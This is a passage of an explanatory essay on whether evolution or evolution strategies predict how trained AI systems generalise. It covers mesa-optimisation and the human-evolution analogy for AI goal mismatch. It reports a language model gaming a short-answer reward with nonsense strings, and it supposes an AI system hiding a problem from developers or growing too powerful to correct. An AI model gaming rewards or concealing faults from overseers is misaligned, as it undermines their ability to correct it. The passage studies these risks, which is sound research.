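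This doesn't mean that evolved abilities work better in unfamiliar environments. *Redefining Fitness* treats fitness as an average over events in an environment, much as the training loss is an average over examples. Selection on that average favours whatever worked in the ancestors' environments. Birds on islands without predators have repeatedly lost the ability to fly, and many of these species died out after people brought rats and cats. In the bracket task, Nested and Equal-Count would have exactly the same fitness if each spent a lifetime labelling a million strings from the training distribution.

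## Experiments on how evolved solutions generalise

The flightless island birds suggest that natural selection can produce bodies that fail in a new environment, but nobody can rerun their history under different conditions. Computer models allow such experiments with both simulated organisms and neural networks trained by random mutation.

### Gene networks in changing environments

The product of one gene can switch another gene on or off. Biologists model these interactions as a network whose connections vary in strength, much like the weights in a neural network. *Evolutionary Connectionism* argues that natural selection on these connections is equivalent to a simple kind of reinforcement learning, one that strengthens links between traits that work well together.

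If so, the methods that stop neural networks from memorising should also help evolution prepare organisms for new environments. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tested this on simulated insect-like creatures with four features, such as front wings and antennae. Each feature had two useful states, and different combinations of these gave eight target forms. Selection favoured only three of the eight, switching from one to the next at regular intervals. The researchers then froze the connections between genes, let creatures develop from random starting levels of gene activity, and counted the forms that appeared. A network that had learned that the features vary independently would produce all eight.

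| Generations before each switch | Forms that the evolved network produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | one compromise, which matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | all three targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| 2 million | the first two targets |
| 4 million | the first target only |

No switching rate produced the whole family of forms. Kouvaris and colleagues then fixed the interval at 20,000 generations and cycled through the three targets 150 times. At first the networks got better at producing both the selected forms and the rest of the family. Later they kept improving on the selected forms but got worse at the others, which is ordinary overfitting. Evolution can therefore memorise recurring environments, although it may have less opportunity than gradient descent to memorise individual events.

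Adding random noise to the targets delayed the overfitting. A penalty on strong connections, equivalent to weight decay, prevented it but still left a substantial error on the full family. A penalty that pushed unnecessary connections to zero worked much better, and those networks produced all eight forms. They also adapted fastest to new targets when only the starting gene activity could evolve. Nearly doubling this penalty stopped the networks from learning anything.

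This success depended on the penalty on connections suiting the family of targets. The features varied independently, and a network with few connections easily represents independent features. Kouvaris and colleagues expect few connections to outperform weak ones only when links between features matter little. The new forms also combined familiar parts, so the experiment didn't test a feature that selection had never favoured.

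Their model also mutated a single genome rather than a population, and kept each change only if fitness rose, much like the method that Whitelam and colleagues compared with gradient descent. It shows that blind mutation can overfit in the same way as gradient descent, but it leaves out sexual reproduction and competition between many variants.

### Why mutation produces simple forms more often

Selection can only act on forms that mutation produces. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argued in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that some forms arise much more often than others. Their *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) summarised this as a strong bias towards forms with simple descriptions.

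*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* illustrates the argument with protein complexes, which are groups of proteins bonded together. A symmetric complex repeats the same bonds, so it takes less information to describe and is more likely to appear by random mutation. Suppose a symmetric complex requires ten particular letters of DNA and an irregular one requires twenty. Then about one random sequence in a million would produce the symmetric complex, compared with one in a trillion for the irregular one.

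This closely resembles the bias of random network parameters towards simple functions, with genomes corresponding to parameter settings and bodily forms to functions. Two of the researchers, Camargo and Louis, worked on both. The counting argument has the same gap here, because simple forms need not arise often.

The evidence is strongest for molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation* also finds the bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer-generated figures designed as a simplified model of how bodies develop. It acknowledges that real development is much harder to study and that there is less data on it. Even where the bias exists, it doesn't guarantee generalisation, because a simple form can be wrong for a new environment, as the corner-seeking mouse's policy was.

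### How evolution strategies work

Evolution strategies apply random variation to the weights of a neural network. In the common version, training starts from weights $\theta$ and makes $N$ copies, adding random numbers $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to every weight in copy $i$. The numbers in $\varepsilon_i$ come from a bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. Each copy then attempts the task and receives a score, and the weights move by

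$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $Z_i$ is how many standard deviations copy $i$ scored above the average copy. Changes that helped pull the weights towards themselves, and changes that hurt push the weights away. The copies are then thrown out and the process repeats. Unlike a natural population, the method has only one surviving line, and it moves by averaging all the copies.

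If $R(\theta)$ is the score for weights $\theta$, the method climbs

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\right],\qquad \nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

so it needs scores but no derivatives. To see why the estimate works, take one weight and a straight slope $g$. The score of a copy is then $R(\theta)+g\sigma\varepsilon$. Multiply it by $\varepsilon$ and average, and the first part vanishes because $\varepsilon$ averages zero. The second part leaves $g\sigma$ because $\varepsilon^2$ averages 1. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the slope.

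$J$ is the average score of the perturbed copies, not the score of the unperturbed network, so it favours solutions that tolerate changes to their weights. For example, a network with one weight might have a narrow peak with a score of $10-400x^2$ and a broad one with $8-50x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the top of each peak.

| Size of perturbation, $\sigma$ | Average score at the narrow peak | Average score at the broad peak |
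|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.84 | 7.98 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 7.5 |

When perturbations are large, the broad peak is better by this measure, even though its top is lower. "Survival of the flattest" in populations with high mutation rates has the same cause.

### Testing robustness on a walking robot

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed that this preference can help or hurt. On one artificial landscape, an evolution strategy with large perturbations crossed a gap with zero reward, where ordinary gradient-following got stuck. On another, it couldn't follow a narrowing path to the highest scores. On a ring-shaped landscape, it settled in the central hole, where the score was lowest, because most of the perturbed copies landed on the high-scoring ring.

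They then compared three ways of training a network with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid robot walk: an evolution strategy; a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of 12,501 networks and keeps only the best 5%; and TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients. All the trained networks scored about 6,000. They took ten networks from each method, perturbed each one 1,000 times, and compared the median score afterwards with the original.

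Networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than those from TRPO or the genetic algorithm. TRPO's networks were also significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO never perturbs the weights at random. The genetic algorithm is the method most like natural selection, yet its networks were the most fragile. The evolution strategy's robustness seems to have come from averaging over large perturbations rather than from mutation and selection as such.

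*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) offers a proof that, with a large enough population, an evolution strategy gives the same update as a standard numerical estimate of the gradient. The proof uses perturbations of the same size for both. However, it doesn't show that either estimate matches the slope at a single point when the perturbations are large, and Lehman and colleagues had denied that match.

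These experiments left open whether a network that tolerates changes to its weights also tolerates changes to its environment. There is no general reason to expect this. For example, a robot might keep walking after small changes to its network's weights but still fall over on ice.

### Language models trained with 30 copies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that evolution strategies could fine-tune language models with billions of weights (train them further for a particular task) using a population of only 30 copies. Early work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights, which made the method look impractical for models this large. Qiu, Gan and colleagues used the Countdown task, in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target number. They trained on 200 problems and tested on 2,000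 others.

They compared the results with two gradient-based reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO generates several answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The table gives test accuracy, where GRPO used groups of 30 answers.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
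| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The advantage over GRPO probably reflects a weak baseline. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained two of the same models on Countdown. With GRPO, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model reached 56.4% and the smallest Llama model 37.6%, far above the GRPO scores in the table. Their evolution strategy reached 53.0% and 15.2%. GRPO also did slightly better in five of six comparisons on other mathematics tasks. They report the best accuracy reached during training, which raises the scores of both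 methods, but this can hardly explain a nearly fourfold difference from the table for GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for giving short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes exploited the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless the reward included a large enough penalty for drifting from the original model. It never did this when trained with the evolution strategy, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that parameter settings close to a solution that exploits the reward rarely earn high reward themselves, so averaging over perturbations rules that solution out.

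That explanation is plausible but has little support. The study trained on two questions, tested on eight, and didn't measure how the score changed around the bad solutions. Robust solutions can also be bad ones. The generally harmful models that Soligo, Turner and co-workers studied tolerated random disturbances better than models that gave only bad medical advice, so an evolution strategy might favour general harmfulness too.

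### Why so few copies are enough

With 30 copies of the model and four billion weights, each update is almost entirely noise. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning moves a model 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of improvement. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from a similar argument that applying evolution strategies directly to all of a language model's weights is ineffective and unstable.

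The premise is right, but the conclusion conflicts with the scores. Moving in an irrelevant direction doesn't harm task performance if the score is flat in that direction, and most directions seem to be nearly flat for a pretrained model. According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, the update can achieve the largest available improvement once the noise is small enough to avoid the curved parts of the landscape.

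The experiments are also limited in what they reveal about evolution because gradient descent had already trained these models on enormous amounts of text, and fine-tuning only adjusted the result. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), which introduced a method called EGGROLL, found that training a language model from the beginning still requires large populations. EGGROLL saves computation by building each random change to a weight matrix from a few short lists of numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two lists with 8,192 numbers in total can replace nearly 17 million separate ones. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that under simple assumptions this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling noise. They tested an improved version in fourteen settings, on models with up to 14 billion weights. Individual tests showed an improvement in eleven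 settings and no significant loss in any.

Useful variants of large pretrained models may be common enough to find by random perturbation. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola randomly perturbed such models, kept the best copies and combined their answers by voting. This did about as well as PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, but in small models useful variants were too rare to find by chance. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 300 perturbations per model, and tested the 20 best copies on new problems. Some of these copies still beat the original in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth did.

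Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, doubt that the gains come from changing the weights. They left the model unchanged and added a random bias to its output scores, which worked as well as changing the weights, or better, on most reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to generating varied answers, selecting and voting.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

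Weight changes in directions that don't affect the new task may still affect abilities the model already had. Abdi and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, while training it on Countdown. Under the evolution strategy with 30 copies, its HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10% from its best value. Much of the decline came after step 200, when the model had almost stopped improving at Countdown. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

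Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) made a broader comparison in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, using Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. They again used 30 copies and trained on 200 examples of each task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | Evolution strategy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
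| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

Training one model on the four tasks in turn with the evolution strategy badly damaged its performance on earlier tasks at 300 steps per task, but not at 100. Even with 100 steps, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, whereas it rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. How much the model forgot therefore depended on the length of training and the ability tested.

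Their explanation is that the weights take a random walk in the directions that don't affect the score. A pure random walk would move $d$ weights a total distance of about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

after $T$ steps. With their step size of 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, this comes to 86.6. The measured distance was 87.3, and GRPO moved the weights only 1.0. The random walk therefore accounts for nearly all the movement, which also explains why stopping early helps.

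Despite the difference in distance, Hoy and colleagues found no drop in accuracy along the straight line between the two trained models, so the methods had reached connected solutions. Both had made similar progress on the trained tasks, but the evolution strategy had also changed much about the model that those tasks didn't test.

### Tests outside the training distribution

Most of these studies test the model on new examples of the trained task or on abilities it already had. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) test whether evolution strategies widen the range of problems a model can solve in several attempts, which can be measured without an unfamiliar environment.

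Hoy and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a model. After training on Countdown alone, the model improved by about three points on mathematics. Its chemistry score rose from 63% to about 69% before any chemistry training. GRPO produced small gains on untrained tasks. However, the evolution strategy's model got slightly worse at yes-or-no questions before it trained on them, so the transfer wasn't general. Dufour and colleagues tested image models on unfamiliar kinds of image, including satellite data. Random changes to the outputs helped substantially on these images, and perturbing all the weights added little. Their method selects and combines variants of a finished model, though, rather than evolving one over many generations.

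A decisive experiment would use a task where two goals fit the training data equally well, such as the maze with the cheese always in the corner. Researchers would train the same network from the same random starting weights with gradient-based reinforcement learning, an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm that recombines its networks. All three methods would train on the same levels until they reached the same training score. After many runs of each, the researchers would move the cheese and count how often each method had produced a network that went to the cheese rather than the corner.

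They should also run gradient training with random noise added to the weights, so that it optimises the average score under perturbation, as an evolution strategy does. If this produced the same goals as the evolution strategy but ordinary gradient training didn't, the preference for robust solutions would be the likely cause. If agents trained by each method went to the corner equally often, the training levels would matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, at least in that maze.

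## Whether human evolution predicts how trained AI systems will behave

Without an experiment like the maze comparison, people who worry about the goals of AI systems often argue from the one case where selection has already produced a general intelligence, which is human evolution. The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through relatives it helps.
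2. It produced people who mostly pursue other things, such as food, sex and friendship. In the ancestral environment, pursuing these usually led to surviving children.
3. The environment changed, and the two came apart. People now use contraception and eat sucralose, which tastes sweet but doesn't nourish them.
4. Gradient descent also selects by outcome, whatever the network is pursuing.
5. A trained AI system may therefore also pursue something else once its environment changes.

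Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. If gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". Its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, can differ from the base objective $O_{\text{base}}$, which is the loss or reward used in training:

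$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right]$$

Training chooses the parameters $\theta$ by how well the policy $\pi_\theta$ scores on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects this choice only through the policy. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same score.

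In these terms, evolution is the outer optimiser and the human brain is a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that such mismatches can exist. They don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rely more heavily on the comparison with human evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the economist Robin Hanson summarises their argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions, just as it would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream. They conclude, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques,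 everyone on Earth will die.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Human evolution could support a weak conclusion, that good performance in training doesn't determine what a system will do elsewhere, or a strong one, that a large and harmful difference is likely. *the evolution argument sucks* (2026), a LessWrong post, accepts that human evolution shows such a mismatch is possible but rejects anything much stronger.

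The weak conclusion doesn't depend on evolution. As a commenter on the post puts it, you can't tell from a low loss how the system achieves it, so you can't infer much about its behaviour outside training without studying it further. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, which were trained by gradient descent and ran past the coin, are direct evidence for this conclusion. The human case adds only that a general intelligence can have this problem too.

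The strong conclusion requires knowing how often mismatches happen and how large they are. A single species can't show how often they happen, so it matters whether the reasons for the human mismatch also apply to AI training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that pursuing substitutes for fitness takes less thinking. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who wants to avoid pain doesn't need that calculation. The other is that early humans couldn't perceive DNA or infer how their actions affected their fitness. Their genes would have had to supply the whole concept of fitness in advance, while hunger and pain connect directly to the senses.

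### Whether people really diverged from what evolution selected

Some critics deny that there was a serious mismatch. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was a huge success in evolutionary terms because it enormously increased the number of humans. The 2026 post adds that natural selection spreads heritable traits rather than molecules of DNA. An organism could easily carry extra copies of its genome in every cell, but this wouldn't make it fitter. On this view, people who hope for a future with many people like themselves want something close to what selection favoured.

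The post also suggests that people with a stronger drive to reproduce might have built less and ended up fewer in number. One commenter doubted that anyone could measure this, and pointed out that people have far fewer babies than they could.

Population growth is a weak reply to an argument about motives, because people who would rather have other things than more children can still have large families when they have no easy way to avoid it. Many had fewer children once contraception gave them the choice. But the critics are right that the mismatch has not been a disaster for human genes so far, so anyone who uses the human case to predict a disaster also needs an argument about what happens when a system with different goals becomes much more powerful.

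### Whether modern humans are a separate training run

Pope accepts that human values differ greatly from genetic fitness, but says this has no bearing on AI. Genes mostly set up a learning process, with rewards such as pleasure and pain, through which people acquire their values during their lives. Ancestral and modern people learn in different environments, so comparing them is like training two copies of a network on different data and finding that they behave differently. In CoinRun, by contrast, the researchers tested the same trained network on new levels.

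He gives the example of a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but that gives other manufacturers no reason to expect theirs to. To repeat evolution's failure by the same mechanism, he argues, developers would have to build a learner whose rewards didn't include human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. The billion figure assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, for each generation of natural selection.

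*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments by analogy. The reply in the same exchange was that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes, and then you can't learn about one from the other.

That answer is right in principle, but it depends on how confident you are that the causes differ. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI training usually produces a large mismatch. If the causes are the same as in evolution, the human mismatch might have had a 90% probability if AI training usually produces one and 30% if it doesn't. Observing the human mismatch would then raise your estimate to 75%. If the causes are unrelated, your estimate should stay at 50%. If you think there is only a 20% chance that the causes are shared, and the human mismatch had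 a 60% probability if they are unrelated, your estimate would rise to 55%, so the human case would be weak evidence.

Pope's objection also leaves out that the human genome moved from one environment to another without changing much. People are born with a liking for sweetness, which led their ancestors to ripe fruit and now leads them to sucralose. The learner and its built-in rewards together worked badly in the new environment. This human case is a poor match for a network whose weights stay fixed after training, but a better match for a system that keeps learning while people use it. Even then, developers can supervise the system and change its rewards, which evolution could not do for an individual person.

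Another reply to Pope is that a mismatch doesn't require two levels of learning. The CoinRun agents had no inner learning process like a brain's, yet they still pursued the wrong thing. This supports the weak conclusion, but the evidence comes from experiments on networks, not from evolution.

One could also compare developers with evolution and a training run with a human lifetime. Developers set the rewards that the network learns from, much as genes determine what people find rewarding. The rewards might not capture what the developers want, and the network might not pursue the rewards. People learn to value things other than their reward signals. For example, a parent who enjoys looking after a child usually wouldn't swap the child for a drug that gave more pleasure. But what people learn to value often stays close to what was rewarding, so this comparison supports the strong conclusion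 less than the evolutionary one does. A commenter on the 2026 post prefers the lifetime comparison because brains and networks learn in more similar ways, but considers experiments on language models better evidence than either comparison.

Pope mainly argues against a related prediction, that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. Such a leap would matter for goals because a system could enter unfamiliar situations before anyone had time to correct it. He attributes the human leap to culture. He estimates that even if people kept only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. He thinks AI developers aren't wasting learning on that scale, so he expects no similar leap. But he allows that progress could become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

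### Whether training is more like breeding dogs

Other critics of the book think selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. A breeder chooses which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as a developer chooses the rewards and the training data. Breeders have bred loyal dogs, which suggests that selection can produce roughly the intended disposition.

*The Standard Analogy* is a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. The optimist expects that dogs bred for intelligence as well as loyalty would stay fairly loyal even as they became smarter than people. The pessimist replies that breeding often goes wrong. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae instead of having fewer young.

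The optimist answers that a careful breeder could have foreseen that selecting hens by their individual egg counts would favour bullies. A hen can outperform her neighbours by laying more eggs or by making them lay fewer, and a breeder who compared whole coops would stop favouring hens that do the latter. AI developers also have more control than breeders because they can give feedback on billions of examples.

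The evidence from networks partly supports the optimist, since moving the coin in a few of CoinRun's training levels helped a lot. But neither a breeder nor a developer can select against behaviour that never appears during selection. A dog that is loyal only because it needs its owner for food may look just like a dog that would be loyal anyway, until it no longer needs its owner to feed it. Similarly, developers can't safely test what a system would do if it had more power than they did. The breeding comparison therefore suggests that large mismatches are less likely in conditions developers can reproduce, but it provides little evidence about other conditions.

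Developers can also correct mistakes much faster than evolution can. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* notes that mammals usually need thousands of years of selection to develop a noticeable new trait, and estimates that evolution is at least 10,000 to 100,000 times slower in calendar time. Contraceptive pills are far too recent for natural selection to have responded much. If an AI system developed a comparable problem, developers could retrain it once they noticed, but the system might hide the problem or become too powerful to correct.

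The speakers in the dialogue also disagree about what people were selected for. The optimist says that if farmers breed cows for milk rather than for "fitness", then nature bred people for finding food, mating and making allies. Described this way, selection produced roughly what it selected for. But you can always make selection look successful by describing its target after seeing the result.

A better test is whether anyone could have predicted the result. The optimist thinks that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun instead of gene frequencies. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise how hard it would have been to predict ice cream. Both can be right because their claims concern different levels of detail. Someone who knew that people liked sugar and fat could have expected rich desserts without being able to predict ice cream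 specifically.

The dialogue's pessimist and optimist disagree about how much detail matters for AI. The pessimist suggests that a good future might require specifying 100 bits of a system's goals correctly, which a random guess would achieve about once in $10^{30}$ tries. The optimist thinks an approximation might be good enough. Neither has a way to measure how many bits must be correct, and human evolution doesn't provide one.

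### Whether training favours inner search

A system that only follows habits will often fail harmlessly in a new environment, while a mesa-optimiser, which searches for ways to reach its goal, may stay competent. The strong conclusion is therefore more worrying if training tends to produce mesa-optimisers.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that variety in the training environments encourages this. In their simple model, training has a total of $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. It can spend them on ready-made behaviour for each of $N$ situations, or on building a searcher that adds $x$ bits of its own in whatever situation it meets. If such a searcher costs $f(x)$, each situation receives

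$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits and the searcher takes $10x$ bits. With five situations, using all of $P$ for ready-made behaviour gives 200 bits per situation, while search gives 100. With a hundred situations, ready-made behaviour gives only 10, while search still gives 100. In this model, every situation needs completely different behaviour. If simple rules work across many situations, the same number of bits of ready-made behaviour can cover many more of them, and search has less of an advantage.

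They also argue that search is a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. A preference for short programs could then produce a general maze-solver even if training used only one maze.

The main objection is that a network can do only a limited amount of computing for each output. Search uses computing that the network could use for better ready-made rules, and gradient descent doesn't strongly favour short programs. The genome is under much more pressure to be compact, so human planning might result from a bottleneck that ordinary networks don't have. Hubinger and colleagues had noted this difference and expected a penalty on computing time to discourage mesa-optimisers. But they also expected such a penalty to make substitute goals more likely in any mesa-optimisers that did appear, since substitutes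 take less computing.

MIRI's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, illustrates the limit on serial computation with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The model has 126 layers with about four consecutive operations each, so it can do only about 500 steps in a row before producing each token (a word or part of a word), although each step includes a vast number of parallel calculations.

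One reply to the objection is that search may be worthwhile in tasks with few shortcuts, such as random mazes. Another is that researchers have found signs that transformers can run something like gradient descent within their layers. This finding led one critic to withdraw an argument that networks could hardly learn such procedures, but it is weak evidence of danger because improving a prediction internally is very different from planning to change the world.

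The most important reply to the computing-budget objection is that a language model can write out its reasoning and read it back, so it can take far more than 500 steps before acting. This makes the objection much weaker for current reasoning models than for a single pass through a network. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that this kind of memory would make search easier. But a model that searches for ways to do what its user asked isn't necessarily pursuing a goal of its own, so the ability to search doesn't show that there is a mismatch.

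### Which differences affect the inference

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* admits that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but says the differences don't change the lesson. This is true of the weak conclusion, because both processes select by outcome. For the strong conclusion, a difference matters if it removes a reason people ended up with substitutes for fitness, or if it makes the mismatch easier to correct.

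| Difference | Effect on the strong conclusion |
|---|---|
| Mutations are random, while gradient steps follow the slope | Little by itself, since neither process checks what the system is pursuing |
| Genes build a learner, while training sets a network's weights directly | Weakens it, but less for systems that keep learning in use |
| Natural selection gives sparse feedback, while training can give feedback on every example | Weakens it for behaviour that the feedback covers |
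| Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, while language models learn about human goals from text | Removes one reason for substitutes, though a model can understand a goal without pursuing it |
| Developers can change the environment and retrain | Weakens it as long as they can see and correct the problem |
| A genome is small, while a large network can store far more patterns | Disputed |

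MIRI thinks AI is less likely to develop human-like values because a model can store much more than a genome can. A genome is too small to contain complete instructions for lying, so genes that made people genuinely honest and friendly were a simple way to make them seem trustworthy. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns in a model, so it can make the model sound friendly without making it actually friendly, just as a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. MIRI adds that even rerunning evolution from the jellyfish stage would almost certainly produce different results.

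This is a good reason not to expect human values to appear automatically in AI systems. But it also undermines evolution as evidence for the strong conclusion, because if the result depends so much on the method of selection, the mismatch that natural selection produced is a poor guide to how large gradient descent's will be. Extra storage could also help a network learn what its developers want in detail, including the exceptions.

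Gradient descent doesn't always store behaviour as separate patterns. For example, models that Soligo, Turner and co-workers trained on bad medical advice became harmful in general. The same tendency could help developers if their examples led a model to a good general disposition, but we can't infer from human evolution how often that would happen.
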